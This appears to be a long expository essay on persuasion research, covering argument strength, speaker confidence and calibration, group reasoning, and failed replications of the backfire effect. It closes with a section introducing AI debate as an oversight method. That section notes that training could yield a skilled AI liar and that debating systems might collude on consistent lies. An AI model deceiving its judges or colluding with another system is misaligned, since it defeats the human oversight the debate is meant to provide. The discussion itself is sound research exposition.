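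The replication reproduced half of the original result. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports that the 2,365 participants found strong arguments more compelling than weak ones. The difference works out to roughly 0.37 standard deviations, but it was not reliably larger among people who enjoyed thinking.

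Petty and Cacioppo pointed to possible faults in the *Many Labs 3* procedure. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) tested some of these, and found the original pattern with a revised procedure but not with the old one. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues, 2017) then repeated the new experiment at nine sites with 1,219 people. With the revised procedure, people who enjoyed thinking again responded more to the quality of the arguments. The effect was much smaller than Luttrell and his colleagues had estimated, and accounted for only about 2% of the variation in people's responses. The researchers also could not confirm that the revised procedure worked better than the old one. It remains unclear why *Many Labs 3*, a much larger study in 2016, had not found the effect.

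O'Keefe had predicted that researchers would defend the theory this way, by blaming the materials when a prediction failed. Luttrell, Petty and Xu at least tested their explanation in a way others could repeat. Their results are still a little awkward for the theory, because the effect that held up most clearly was that strong arguments persuade more than weak ones, which pretesting comes closest to guaranteeing. The more informative claim, about who responds most to argument quality, held up only as a small effect that needs a large sample to detect.

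### Weak arguments that dilute strong ones

In *The paradox of argument strength*, Obermaier and Koch (2024) found that adding weak reasons to a message can make it less persuasive, which would not happen if people simply added up the reasons. In one of their four experiments, people read an interview with a politician who supported a new railway route. Those who read only that it would save passengers 30 minutes rated the project 3.75 out of 5 on average, while those who also read that the route would have fewer curves, less noise and less vibration rated it 3.47. In another experiment, a plan to renovate a swimming pool scored 4.32 when the only reason was a cleaner heating system, and 4.04 when the article added four minor improvements, such as removing scratches from the tiles.

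Readers seemed to average the reasons instead of adding them, but only when the extra reasons were clearly weak. In an experiment on medical check-ups, the prospect of detecting heart disease early produced a rating of 3.56 by itself. Adding trivial benefits, such as a free video about cholesterol, lowered the rating to 3.11, whereas adding moderately good ones, such as advice on diet, raised it to 4.07.

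Averaging looks like a mistake, because half an hour saved is worth no less on a quiet train than on a noisy one. It could be reasonable if readers took a trivial argument as a sign that the speaker had little else to offer. Obermaier and Koch did not ask readers about their reasoning, so the results fit either explanation. They also always placed the weak arguments first and chose topics that mattered little to their readers. Readers who cared more might have treated the same arguments differently. The strong and weak reasons differed in how attractive the benefits were, as did most of the original exam arguments. If the effect holds more widely, a speaker who honestly lists every small advantage of a plan will sometimes be less persuasive than one who mentions only the best.

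## From 2004: Speakers' confidence and the effect of an opposing argument

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who had estimated the chance that stocks would rise. According to Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, both advisers leaned the same way on each of 24 stocks and were right about 18 of them, but the "extreme" adviser was 15 percentage points more confident than the "moderate" one. If the moderate adviser gave a stock a 65% chance of rising, the extreme adviser gave it 80%. Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001) reports that two thirds of the students would rather hire the extreme adviser.

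The moderate adviser was also better calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the stocks he gives a 70% chance of rising do rise. In their third experiment, Price and Stone found that the extreme adviser's confidence made students think he knew more and had made more correct calls. Price and Stone took this as evidence of the confidence heuristic.

The students' preference is easier to understand if they judged the advisers one stock at a time. Suppose one adviser is always 75% sure, the other is always 90% sure, and both are right about 18 stocks out of 24. The surer adviser is closer to the truth on those 18 stocks and further from it on the other six. His larger errors on the six outweigh his smaller errors on the 18, so his average squared error is 0.21, compared with 0.19 for the other adviser. But a student who counts how often each adviser came closer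 will prefer the surer one.

The evidence is mixed on whether people who enjoy thinking are less impressed by confidence. Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that they preferred the extreme adviser more strongly than others did. However, *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that reflective thinkers considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones. Advisers could also seem more expert if their confidence varied from one forecast to the next, even if this lowered their average confidence. This is a sensible cue, since an adviser who knows the subject should be able to tell easy forecasts from hard ones.

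### When a confident speaker turns out to be wrong

*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) examines what happens when a confident witness makes a mistake. The psychology writer Jarrett describes its two experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (2007). In the first, 48 students read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript, in which a key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted uncertainty. In two versions, the witness wrongly said that a campus thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said.

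Students found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when the testimony did not include the error, but less credible when it did. A prosecution witness who made the mistake but had admitted uncertainty was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as a confident witness who made no mistake. Only about a dozen people read each version, but the second experiment found a similar reversal among 103 people who judged two witnesses to a car accident. They believed the confident witness more until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day. They then found the unconfident witness more credible.

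The mistakes in the second experiment had nothing to do with the accident, but they helped show whether each witness's confidence was a good guide to his accuracy. A witness who is certain about something false gives people reason to doubt him when he is certain again, while a hesitant witness who makes the same mistake was right to hesitate. Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) argue in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* that people assume a speaker's confidence matches his accuracy until they have evidence about how well it does. In two further experiments with opposing witnesses, neither confidence nor accuracy alone could explain whom people believed. Young children seem not to compare the two. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports that children aged five and six used both confidence and accuracy to judge informants, but only adults discredited informants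 whose confidence did not match their accuracy.

Tenney and her colleagues told their readers that the witness was wrong. Sah and colleagues tested how much people's response to confidence depends on having that information. Participants estimated people's weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders, and could win lottery tickets for accuracy. After a first guess, they saw an estimate from an adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body, and could then revise their own. Confident advisers were on average 95% sure of their estimates and unconfident ones 30%. The researchers varied accuracy separately, so an adviser was either right about five photographs in a row or wrong about all five.

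In the first study, 184 participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs. Afterwards they rated the confident adviser as more credible than the unconfident one when both had been right (4.00 against 3.67 on a five-point scale), but less credible when both had been wrong (2.23 against 2.84). Confidence did not reliably affect how closely they followed the advice.

The second study, with 377 participants, made information about the adviser's accuracy free, unavailable or costly. In the costly version, participants could pay one lottery ticket before each photograph to find out afterwards how close the adviser had been. This was expensive because they could win at most two tickets per photograph. The table shows how far participants moved towards the adviser's estimate, as a fraction of the distance from their first guess. Someone who guessed 150 pounds, heard 170 and settled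 on 160 would score 0.5.

| Information about the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Unavailable | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Costly | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance, but the other two are reliable. When participants could not check, they moved almost all the way to the confident adviser's estimate, whether or not it was right. They had reason to, since they had no other information and the adviser claimed to have seen a better picture. They were more cautious when rating the adviser than when revising their estimates. They rated the confident adviser's credibility at 3.54, compared with 4.41 for an equally confident adviser whom other participants had seen to be right.

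The results were more concerning when participants had to pay for information. Only 35% of those with a confident adviser paid at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one, so confidence made people less willing to check the advice as well as more willing to follow it. Among those who never paid, the confident adviser moved people about twice as far as the unconfident one (0.83 against 0.42). Among those who paid, confidence made no difference to how far they moved. However, participants chose whether to pay, so those who did may have been less impressed by confidence to begin with.

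Price and Stone's students also received feedback on the advisers and still preferred the overconfident one. Sah and colleagues suggest that the students had less reason to keep track, since they made no forecasts of their own and apparently had no money at stake. The gap in confidence was also only 15 points, instead of about 65, and was harder to recognise as overconfidence. Poor calibration may do little to put people off an adviser if they have to work it out from two dozen forecasts.

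People often can't easily check a language model's answer, and a longer explanation can then make it more convincing, much as an adviser's confidence does. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, participants trusted longer explanations more even when the extra length did not make the answer more accurate. Checking an answer takes time, and Sah's results suggest that people are least likely to do so when the advice already sounds convincing.

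### Arguments against confidence in groups

Sah's advisers gave a number without reasons, so participants could judge only the speaker. People discussing a problem can also judge the arguments, but earlier research had suggested that confidence still matters a great deal in groups. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, cite a 1997 experiment in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs adopted the more confident partner's answer when it was right, and seven out of 12 did so when it was wrong.

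Trouche and colleagues looked for problems on which arguments had the best chance of outweighing confidence. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much is the ball? The right answer is 5 cents. Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

In the first experiment, 42 students answered three such puzzles and then read a short argument from another student. The arguments were printed, so they had no tone of voice, and the researchers chose ones without phrases such as "it's obvious". Students changed their answer in 18 of the 40 cases where they had the wrong answer and read an argument for the right one, and in none of the 35 cases where they had the right answer and read an argument for the wrong one.

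A second experiment tested whether confident people are harder to persuade. It used this puzzle: Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at the unmarried Patrick, and if she is not, the married Paul is looking at her. Most people say there is no way to know, because they aren't told whether Linda is married.

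Of 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer, 65 (39%) changed to the right one after reading this argument, and 62 of them could then explain it correctly. None of the 19 who had understood the puzzle from the start was persuaded by an argument for the wrong answer. Of those who were wrong, 35% chose the highest point on the confidence scale, "As confident as the things I'm most confident about". The more confident half of this group changed their minds about as often as the less confident half (42% and 36%).

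The argument could have worked because it sounded clever. To rule this out, the researchers changed the question to whether a married person was looking at another married person, which the puzzle doesn't give enough information to determine. They showed people the same arguments, and only one of 26 abandoned the right answer, so the wording had little effect once the logic no longer fitted the question.

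Confidence has more opportunity to influence people in face-to-face discussion. In the third experiment, students solved the puzzle about Linda alone and then in groups of three to five. The share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. In 11 groups, at least one member had solved it alone, and all 11 adopted the right answer, including four in which the most confident member had started with a wrong one. In five groups, a single student persuaded everyone else. The researchers left out another group that had a correct member but rejected the answer on the reasonable grounds that a widower may be neither married nor unmarried.

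More than half of the students in the successful groups (31 out of 55) then solved two new puzzles alone, one of which required the opposite answer. They had learned the reasoning rather than just deferring to someone who sounded sure. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier tested this differently, with large groups, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*. The right answer to a reasoning problem spread when people could discuss the problem, but little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers.

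The fourth experiment gave arithmetic problems to 151 children aged about ten. On two of the problems, 14 of the 15 groups that had a correct member adopted the right answer, including 11 of the 12 groups in which no correct member was the single most confident. In a third problem, a collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. He has made €20, but many people say €10 because they count the repurchase at a higher price as a loss. Only eight of the 13 groups with a correct member got this problem right, and confidence predicted the outcome about as well as correctness did. Trouche and colleagues suggest that children could work out the right answer without being able to explain what was wrong with the tempting one. They have not tested this explanation, but it would mean that people arguing for a correct answer sometimes need to show why the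 wrong answer is wrong as well as why theirs is right.

### Producing arguments and judging them

These results fit a theory that the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in 2011. As Mercier (2025) explains in *Reasoning and Argumentation*, the theory holds that reasoning evolved for exchanging reasons with other people. Many psychologists had seen it as a way for individuals to correct their own intuitive mistakes. A person reasoning alone mostly finds arguments for what she already believes. In an interview with ProSocial World (2018), Mercier and Sperber describe people's production of reasons as "biased and lazy" and their evaluation of others' reasons as "much more objective and demanding". Reasoning should therefore work better in a group whose members disagree, because they spend more time judging one another's arguments. Mercier adds that the members also need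 a common interest in getting the answer right.

The puzzle about Linda illustrates the difference between producing an argument and judging one. Only 19 of the 215 people in the second experiment solved it alone, but another 62 recognised and could repeat the right argument once somebody gave it to them. This is weaker evidence for the evolutionary part of the theory. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, as with a crossword, and that would produce the same pattern whatever reasoning evolved for. People also often misjudged the argument, since 61% of those who were wrong kept their answer after reading a valid proof.

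Puzzles are also an unusually favourable case. Researchers call a problem demonstrable if someone who has the right answer can prove it to others using ideas they already accept. The listeners must know enough to recognise the proof, and the person who has it needs the ability, motivation and time to explain it. Trouche and colleagues use these conditions to explain why discussion failed in some earlier studies. In one, 13-year-olds gave worse answers after discussing a physics problem that depended on the difference between ordinary and angular speed, which they had probably never studied. Given what the group knew, the children with the wrong answer may well have had the more sensible arguments.

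Demonstrable problems also contain all the facts that a listener needs, so nobody had to wonder whether Paul was married. Patients cannot check a doctor's report of ten drug trials by reasoning alone, so they must rely on what they know about the doctor. The experiments therefore show that people can give an argument more weight than a speaker's confidence when the argument alone can settle the question, which it cannot do in most disputes about medicine, politics or history.

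### When both sides make their case

In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, the political scientists Chong and Druckman (2007) studied competing arguments on questions without a provable answer. A frame presents an issue in terms of one consideration. For example, a limit on urban growth can be described as a way to protect open land or as a cause of higher housing costs. They first tested which frames people found strong, then showed participants different combinations of frames for and against a policy. One experiment was about urban growth, and another was about whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally.

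In Chong and Druckman's experiments, the strength of a frame mattered more than how often people saw it. Two opposing strong frames largely cancelled each other out. When a strong frame met a weak one, the strong one prevailed. In some cases the weak frame pushed people further towards the other side than silence would have, even though it was the only case for its side. Obermaier and Koch later found that weak reasons can also make a speaker's own strong reasons less persuasive.

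Repetition did not make up for a weak frame, which is encouraging for anyone who worries that the side that repeats itself most will win. But Chong and Druckman measured strength by people's reactions, so O'Keefe's objection applies here too, and a strong frame may have little evidence behind it. Cancelling out is also not always desirable, because if the evidence clearly favours one side, two equally appealing frames will leave people less persuaded of that side's position than they should be.

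The effects of skilled advocacy are difficult to measure by comparing lawyers' records, because better lawyers may attract clients with stronger cases. Abrams and Yoon (2007), in *The Luck of the Draw*, avoided this problem by studying felony cases in Las Vegas, where the public defender's office assigned cases to its lawyers at random. Each lawyer should have received a similar mix of clients, so lasting differences in results should come from the lawyers themselves. Abrams and Yoon found no statistical difference by gender or law school, but Hispanic lawyers obtained sentences up to 26% shorter on average than black or white lawyers did.

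These differences are not a measure of rhetoric, because most felony cases in the United States end in a guilty plea, without a jury hearing the defence lawyer speak. Abrams and Yoon found evidence that different approaches to plea bargaining explained part of the variation in sentences. A lawyer who gets a good result may have judged correctly which offer to accept, or won the client's trust, without being especially eloquent.

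Anderson and Heaton, in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, studied murder cases in Philadelphia, where one in five defendants too poor to hire a lawyer was randomly assigned a public defender and the rest received private lawyers appointed by the court. Compared with the appointed lawyers, public defenders reduced their clients' murder conviction rate by 19%, the chance of a life sentence by 62% and the expected time in prison by 24%. The two systems may differ in how lawyers investigate and prepare a case as well as in how they argue it. Researchers would have to give different lawyers the same evidence and the same jury to isolate the effect of rhetoric. They would also need to know which defendants were guilty to find out whether the better lawyers made verdicts more accurate.

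## 2010 to 2023: The backfire effect and its failed replications

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* that students' views on capital punishment became more extreme after they read two equally good studies with opposite conclusions, even though such studies gave them little reason to change their minds. This result helped inspire research on the backfire effect, in which a correction makes people believe a falsehood more strongly than before.

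The psychologists surveyed 151 Stanford students and picked 24 firm supporters of capital punishment and 24 firm opponents. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers varied which method produced which finding, so neither side always had the better method. For each study, students saw the result alone first, then the details, some criticisms and a reply to them.

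The table shows students' ratings of each study's quality on a scale from −8 to 8. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) reprints these ratings and adds those of 118 participants in an online repeat of the experiment.

| Readers | Study that found deterrence | Study that found none |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters, 1979 | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| Opponents, 1979 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
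| Supporters, repeat | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Opponents, repeat | −0.6 | 2.3 |

Both times, each side gave the higher rating to the study that agreed with it, a pattern psychologists call biased assimilation. The ratings measure only what people thought of each study, and a reader can think poorly of a study and still change her mind because of it. The ratings therefore don't show that people fail to absorb unwelcome evidence, although the term suggests this.

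Under Bayes' rule, it can be reasonable to trust a study less because it contradicts one's beliefs. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the death penalty deters murder and expects 70% of studies to be sound. Sound studies always find the truth, while flawed ones find deterrence half the time whatever the truth is. If she reads a study that finds no deterrence, she should lower her estimate of the chance that it is sound from 70% to 32%, because a flaw is the likelier explanation. If the study finds deterrence, she should raise her estimate to 81%. She would then rate two equally careful studies very differently, but the one that finds no deterrence should still reduce her confidence in deterrence from 90% to 61%. If she reads both, they cancel out and she should return to 90%. Biased ratings can therefore be reasonable, but on these assumptions she should not become more extreme after reading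 both studies.

### Reported change and measured change

The Stanford students seemed to have become more extreme. Asked how their views had changed, again on a scale from −8 to 8, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of capital punishment and opponents 1.7 points further against it. But earlier, when they had seen only the results, both groups had reported moving towards each finding. Opponents, for example, reported becoming 0.4 points more favourable after learning that one study had found deterrence, but 0.9 points less favourable after reading the details and criticisms of that study.

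People's reports of how much their own opinions have changed are weak evidence. To answer accurately, a student has to remember what she thought before and compare it with what she thinks now. She may instead answer a simpler question, such as which side she is on. She has also just written an essay explaining her verdict on the study, which may make her feel surer than she was. Researchers can avoid these problems by asking for her opinion before and after the reading and calculating the difference themselves.

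Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found polarization on capital punishment when people reported their own change. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared attitudes before and after has found polarization. But Kuhn and Lao (1996) concluded in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* that mixed evidence does occasionally make moderate views more extreme. They also concluded that researchers had been counting people as polarized who had started out neutral and simply formed an opinion.

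The original experiment also had no control group. Every student read both studies, so Lord and colleagues could not tell what effect either study would have had by itself.

### Corrections about weapons in Iraq

In *When Corrections Fail*, the political scientists Nyhan and Reifler (2010) tested corrections within news stories, where people often encounter them. In autumn 2005 they gave 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest a mock article about a speech by President George W. Bush. The article quoted him saying there had been a risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. Some students, chosen at random, read a version that also described the Duelfer Report, which found that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction and no active programme to make them when the United States invaded.

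All the students then rated their agreement with a statement that Iraq had possessed such weapons but Saddam had hidden or destroyed them just before American troops arrived. Among the 33 conservatives, 32% of those who had not read the correction agreed, compared with 64% of those who had. Among the other 97 students, agreement was 22% without the correction and 13% with it.

The backfire among conservatives was statistically significant, but the gap would almost have disappeared if three or four of the conservatives who read the correction had answered differently. The statement also combined several claims, so a conservative who had just read that Iraq had no stockpiles might have agreed with it because it offered an explanation of why nobody had found any.

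Nyhan and Reifler proposed that backfire comes from counter-arguing. A person who reads an unwelcome correction searches her memory for objections to it. If she searches hard enough, she may finish with more reasons for her original belief in mind than she had at the start, and so report a stronger belief. This resembles the elaboration likelihood model's account of biased thinking. Counter-arguing also explains why a correction could strengthen a belief, which distrust of the media does not, because a reader who considers a newspaper worthless should treat its correction as having a likelihood ratio of 1 and leave her belief unchanged. However, the researchers did not record what students thought as they read, so they had no direct evidence of counter-arguing.

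They ran a second round of experiments in spring 2006 with 197 students. One article quoted Bush's claim that his tax cuts had increased government revenue. Among conservatives, 67% agreed with Bush when the article included a correction saying that revenue had fallen sharply, compared with 36% when it didn't. Another article corrected the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research, when he had only limited federal funding for it. This correction worked for moderates and conservatives but had no reliable effect on liberals. Attributing the articles to Fox News instead of the *New York Times* did not reliably change the effect of any correction.

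The second round also repeated the Iraq experiment, the source of the paper's best-known result, with a simpler article and question. This time the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that conservatives had come to care less about the war, that the Bush administration had stopped using the weapons to justify it, or that the simpler question left less room for counter-arguing. The correction still failed among conservative students who considered Iraq the country's most important problem, but there were only eight of them. A fifth correction, of a claim in the film *Fahrenheit 9/11*, had no notable effect. Corrections had therefore backfired in two of the paper's five tests.

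The reversal did little to slow the finding's spread. The *Washington Post* covered the research before the journal printed it, as Nyhan noted in *Corrections research in Washington Post*. Altmetric's page for *When Corrections Fail* lists mentions by 113 news outlets and on 20 Wikipedia pages. In 2017, *Nudges in a post-truth world* described the 2005 experiment as a famous illustration of an effect that researchers had documented "many times". A journalist who believed the finding might reasonably decide not to correct a false claim.

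### The search for backfire in larger samples

Nyhan and Reifler, with colleagues in 2014 and on their own in 2015, also found that correcting a myth about vaccines could reduce willingness to be vaccinated among people who already disliked vaccines. This differs from the effect in the Iraq experiment, since a person can accept that a myth is false and still feel uneasy after reading about side effects. Haglin (2017), in *The limitations of the backfire effect*, tried to replicate the vaccine result and found no backfire. *Processing political misinformation* reports two experiments in which people believed false political claims less after reading an explanation than before, with no sign of backfire.

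The political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter expected to find backfire across the political spectrum. In a 2016 interview with the journalism institute Poynter, they described showing 8,100 people corrections of politicians' claims on 36 issues. They did this at the height of a presidential campaign, using the most controversial statements they could find. Only the correction about Iraqi weapons backfired, and the effect disappeared when they asked a simpler question. People were especially willing to accept corrections of politicians on the other side, but most also moved at least part of the way when the correction was unwelcome. By 2019 the project had grown to five experiments, 52 issues and more than 10,100 people, and Wood and Porter concluded that none of the corrections had triggered backfire.

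Guess and Coppock returned to the design of the capital punishment experiment and added the comparisons it lacked. They randomly assigned people to read two studies that found deterrence, two that found the opposite, one of each, or various combinations with inconclusive studies. *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)* reports 686 participants. On a seven-point scale, belief in deterrence was about one point higher among people who read two studies that found deterrence than among those who read two that found the opposite. The difference was similar for supporters and opponents of capital punishment.

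In another experiment, 1,169 people watched two videos about the minimum wage and then named the hourly amount they preferred. The table shows how far two videos on the same side moved that amount, compared with one video from each side.

| View beforehand | Two videos for a rise | Two videos against |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed to a rise | +$0.60 | −$0.70 |
| In between | +$1.51 | −$0.93 |
| In favour of a rise | +$1.40 | −$1.70 |

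The 60-cent increase among opponents could be due to chance, but every group moved in the direction of the videos. The third experiment, on gun control, used a nationally representative sample of 2,122 people shortly after a mass shooting in Orlando. Opinions hardly moved in most comparisons. The clearest effect was that supporters of stricter laws became about seven percentage points less likely to support them after reading evidence that such laws do not work, which is the opposite of backfire.

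Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates were in the direction of the information, although only 11 were statistically significant. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that averages cannot rule out backfire in some individuals. If nine people in a group lower their belief by ten points and one raises it by ten, the average still falls by eight. They also note that people may react differently in a heated argument than they do to a dry description of a study.

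### How measurement can imitate backfire

Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer argued in 2020 that some apparent backfire effects came from poor measurement. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, a replication study, summarises part of their case. Most studies that found backfire had measured belief with a single question, and answers to a single question vary for reasons unrelated to belief. People may misread the question, choose carelessly between two points on the scale, or be in a bad mood.

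Such variation can create false backfire through regression to the mean, the tendency of people with extreme scores to score closer to the average next time. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people. If the average stays the same, the expected result for people who gave a particular first answer is:

expected second answer = average + reliability × (first answer − average)

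Suppose people rate their belief in a myth from 0 to 100, the average is 50 and the reliability is 0.5. People who first answered 10 will average 30 the next time, even if nothing has happened in between. If they read a correction in the meantime, a researcher who looks only at this group will see belief rise by 20 points and may blame the correction. Among people who first answered 90, belief will fall by 20 points, which makes a useless correction look effective. With four equally good questions instead of one, the reliability would be 0.8 and each change only 8 points.

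Researchers can remove this error with a control group, because that group's answers also drift back towards the average. Without one, changes on either side are hard to interpret. In *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and Its Antithesis* (2010), 187 students read material either for or against the death penalty. Opponents became less opposed, while supporters did not change. The material may have changed the opponents' views, but some of them may also have answered more strongly than usual the first time.

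Nyhan and Reifler compared randomly assigned groups after the reading, so regression to the mean does not explain their result. Unreliable questions instead make chance differences between small groups larger, in both directions. If researchers test several issues and subgroups, some corrections will appear to backfire and others to work unusually well. Guess and Coppock suggest that backfire may also get more attention because an experiment can demonstrate that it happened but cannot prove that it never does.

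Participants may also guess the purpose of the experiment, as nearly all did in one study cited by Swire-Thompson and her colleagues. A conservative who realises that a researcher wants him to admit that Bush was wrong may refuse to do so on the questionnaire, whatever he privately believes.

Better measurement also weakened the evidence for a second kind of backfire, in which a correction makes a myth more familiar by repeating it. The theory resembles the sleeper effect. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* explains that this kind of backfire should appear only after a delay, once people remember the claim better than the correction. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* reports a failed attempt to reproduce one such result. The study measured each belief with several questions before the correction, immediately afterwards and a week later. *Examining the replicability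 of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, however, reports that readers who doubted a correction showed backfire in their open-ended answers but not on rating scales.

### Parallel persuasion

Coppock proposed replacing the old view with one he calls persuasion in parallel. When groups that disagree about a policy receive the same information, their opinions move in the same direction and by similar amounts, so the distance between them stays roughly constant. The typical change is small, about five percentage points or a tenth of a standard deviation.

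One of Coppock's examples is a newspaper article in which Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, argued for a flat income tax. Coppock and two colleagues randomly assigned people to read the article or nothing, then asked them to rate their support for a flat tax on a seven-point scale. In an online sample, the article raised support by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats. In a sample of people who worked in or around policymaking, it raised support by 0.52 points among Republicans and 0.29 among Democrats, though the increase among these Democrats could be due to chance.

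Both parties moved towards Paul's position, but Republicans moved about twice as far. Coppock treats this as parallel because the direction is the same. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), a written discussion of his book, the political scientist John Sides asks whether movement should count as parallel when one party moves two or three times as far as the other. Such a difference could gradually widen a disagreement even if no message backfired. Diana Mutz raises the related problem that groups moving in parallel never reach agreement.

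Coppock's theory also excludes messages about which groups hold which views. Learning that Republicans in Congress support a bill usually makes Republican voters like it more and Democratic voters like it less. Sides argues that such cues are so common in politics that experiments without them may describe little of what voters encounter. These cues may help explain why the parties have moved apart on many issues even though both respond to arguments in the same direction. People who follow different news sources also see different arguments, which could separate them further.

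The failure to find backfire does not show that people reason without bias. Andrew Little, another critic, expects people who want to reach a particular conclusion to give unwelcome evidence too little weight, which would reduce its effect without reversing it. A listener whose confidence should fall from 90% to 61% but falls only to 85% has moved in the right direction but still ignored most of the evidence. James Druckman adds that Coppock did not measure or vary people's motives. Coppock told a university audience that his chapter on what the findings mean for theories of reasoning was "probably the shakiest portion" of the manuscript.

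### Corrected facts and unchanged attitudes

Someone can accept a corrected fact without changing their opinion of a policy. In the interview with Poynter, Wood said that people who had read corrections held the same policy preferences as people who had not, even though they knew the facts better. He and Porter later found with Nyhan and Reifler that correcting facts often left attitudes unchanged.

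In Guess and Coppock's capital punishment experiment, replacing two studies against deterrence with two studies for it raised opponents' belief in deterrence by about 1.0 point, but their support for capital punishment by only about 0.2. Among supporters, the two increases were about 1.0 and 0.7. The opponents need not have been stubborn, since a fact should change an attitude only as far as the attitude depends on it. Someone who opposes executions because courts sometimes convict the innocent, or because she thinks killing is wrong, can accept that executions deter murder and still oppose them.

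Corrections and arguments also lose some of their effect over time. Coppock found that persuasive effects after ten days were typically between a third and a half of their original size. The flat tax article kept more of its effect in the online sample, 80% among Republicans and 58% among Democrats, but less than half among the policy professionals. In the one study that followed people for 30 days, the effect shrank by day 10 and then stayed about the same. Some dialogues with language models have since produced longer-lasting change.

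Nyhan argued in 2021 that this kind of fading, rather than backfire, helps explain why false political beliefs survive. A voter may read a correction once but hear the false claim every week from politicians she trusts. If he is right, fact-checkers should repeat their corrections rather than avoid making them for fear of backfire.

### Does the absence of backfire mean that people follow evidence?

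Wood and Porter concluded that people generally heed factual information. In their experiments, people who read accurate corrections did become more accurate, but someone who believed whatever they had read most recently would have given the same answers as someone who weighed the evidence carefully. To distinguish these two kinds of reader, researchers would have to include bad corrections, such as a false "correction" of a true claim or a correction that rests on a worthless study.

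In Guess and Coppock's gun control experiment, one group read that a study by "Kramer and Perry" had found fewer gun deaths and assaults in states with strict gun laws. Another group read that the same study had found more. Guess and Coppock had invented the study, and the two descriptions were almost identical apart from the result and the graphs. The capital punishment studies were also invented. Participants had no way to know this, and it is reasonable to move towards a finding that looks scientific. But people who do so could be persuaded by a dishonest researcher as easily as by an honest one.

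The flat tax article reflects less well on its readers, because they could see its reasoning. Coppock says that it "lacks strong evidence for its claims", yet it persuaded members of both parties in the online sample. He did not test a better-supported version, so the experiment cannot show how much more persuasive good evidence would have been. In the Dutch study of arguments for an oral exam, good evidence was no more persuasive than poor evidence. In the discussion with Coppock's critics, Mutz recalls older studies in which longer messages persuaded people more than shorter ones even though they added nothing new, and asks how much the specific information matters.

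A suitable experiment would measure people's beliefs, then compare a correction that cites ten careful trials with one that makes the same claim but cites a single poor trial. If the beliefs were about a fact, researchers could use Bayes' rule to predict how much further the better-supported correction should move each person. Little points out that the rule is hard to apply to an attitude, because support for a policy is not a probability that something is true.

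## 2018 to 2024: AI debate is proposed as oversight and first tested on human judges

A person supervising an AI system that knows more than they do may be no better able to check its claims than Guess and Coppock's readers were. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed giving the supervisor a second AI system with an incentive to expose the first one's mistakes.

Developers often train AI systems by having people rate what the systems do. For work that people cannot judge, Irving and colleagues, who were then at OpenAI, suggested training systems to play a game instead:

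1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system said the most true and useful things.
5. The winner receives a reward at the loser's expense, so training makes both systems better at winning.

The two systems may give the same answer, though most later experiments assigned them opposite ones. Once the systems are trained, users can ask for an answer without running the debate.

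In one example, two AI systems debate where the judge should go on holiday. The first says Alaska and the second says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second says that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped the debate early might not remember the passport or know about the express service. The debate should end only when neither side has anything left to say that would change the judge's mind.

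The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a lying system will usually lose to one that exposes the lie, so training will favour honesty; otherwise, training will produce a skilled liar. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that training a very capable system to be convincing sounds dangerous. But they thought that making the contest less competitive, for example by rewarding both systems whenever both seemed honest, would let the systems collude on a consistent set of lies.

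### How one line of argument can settle a large question

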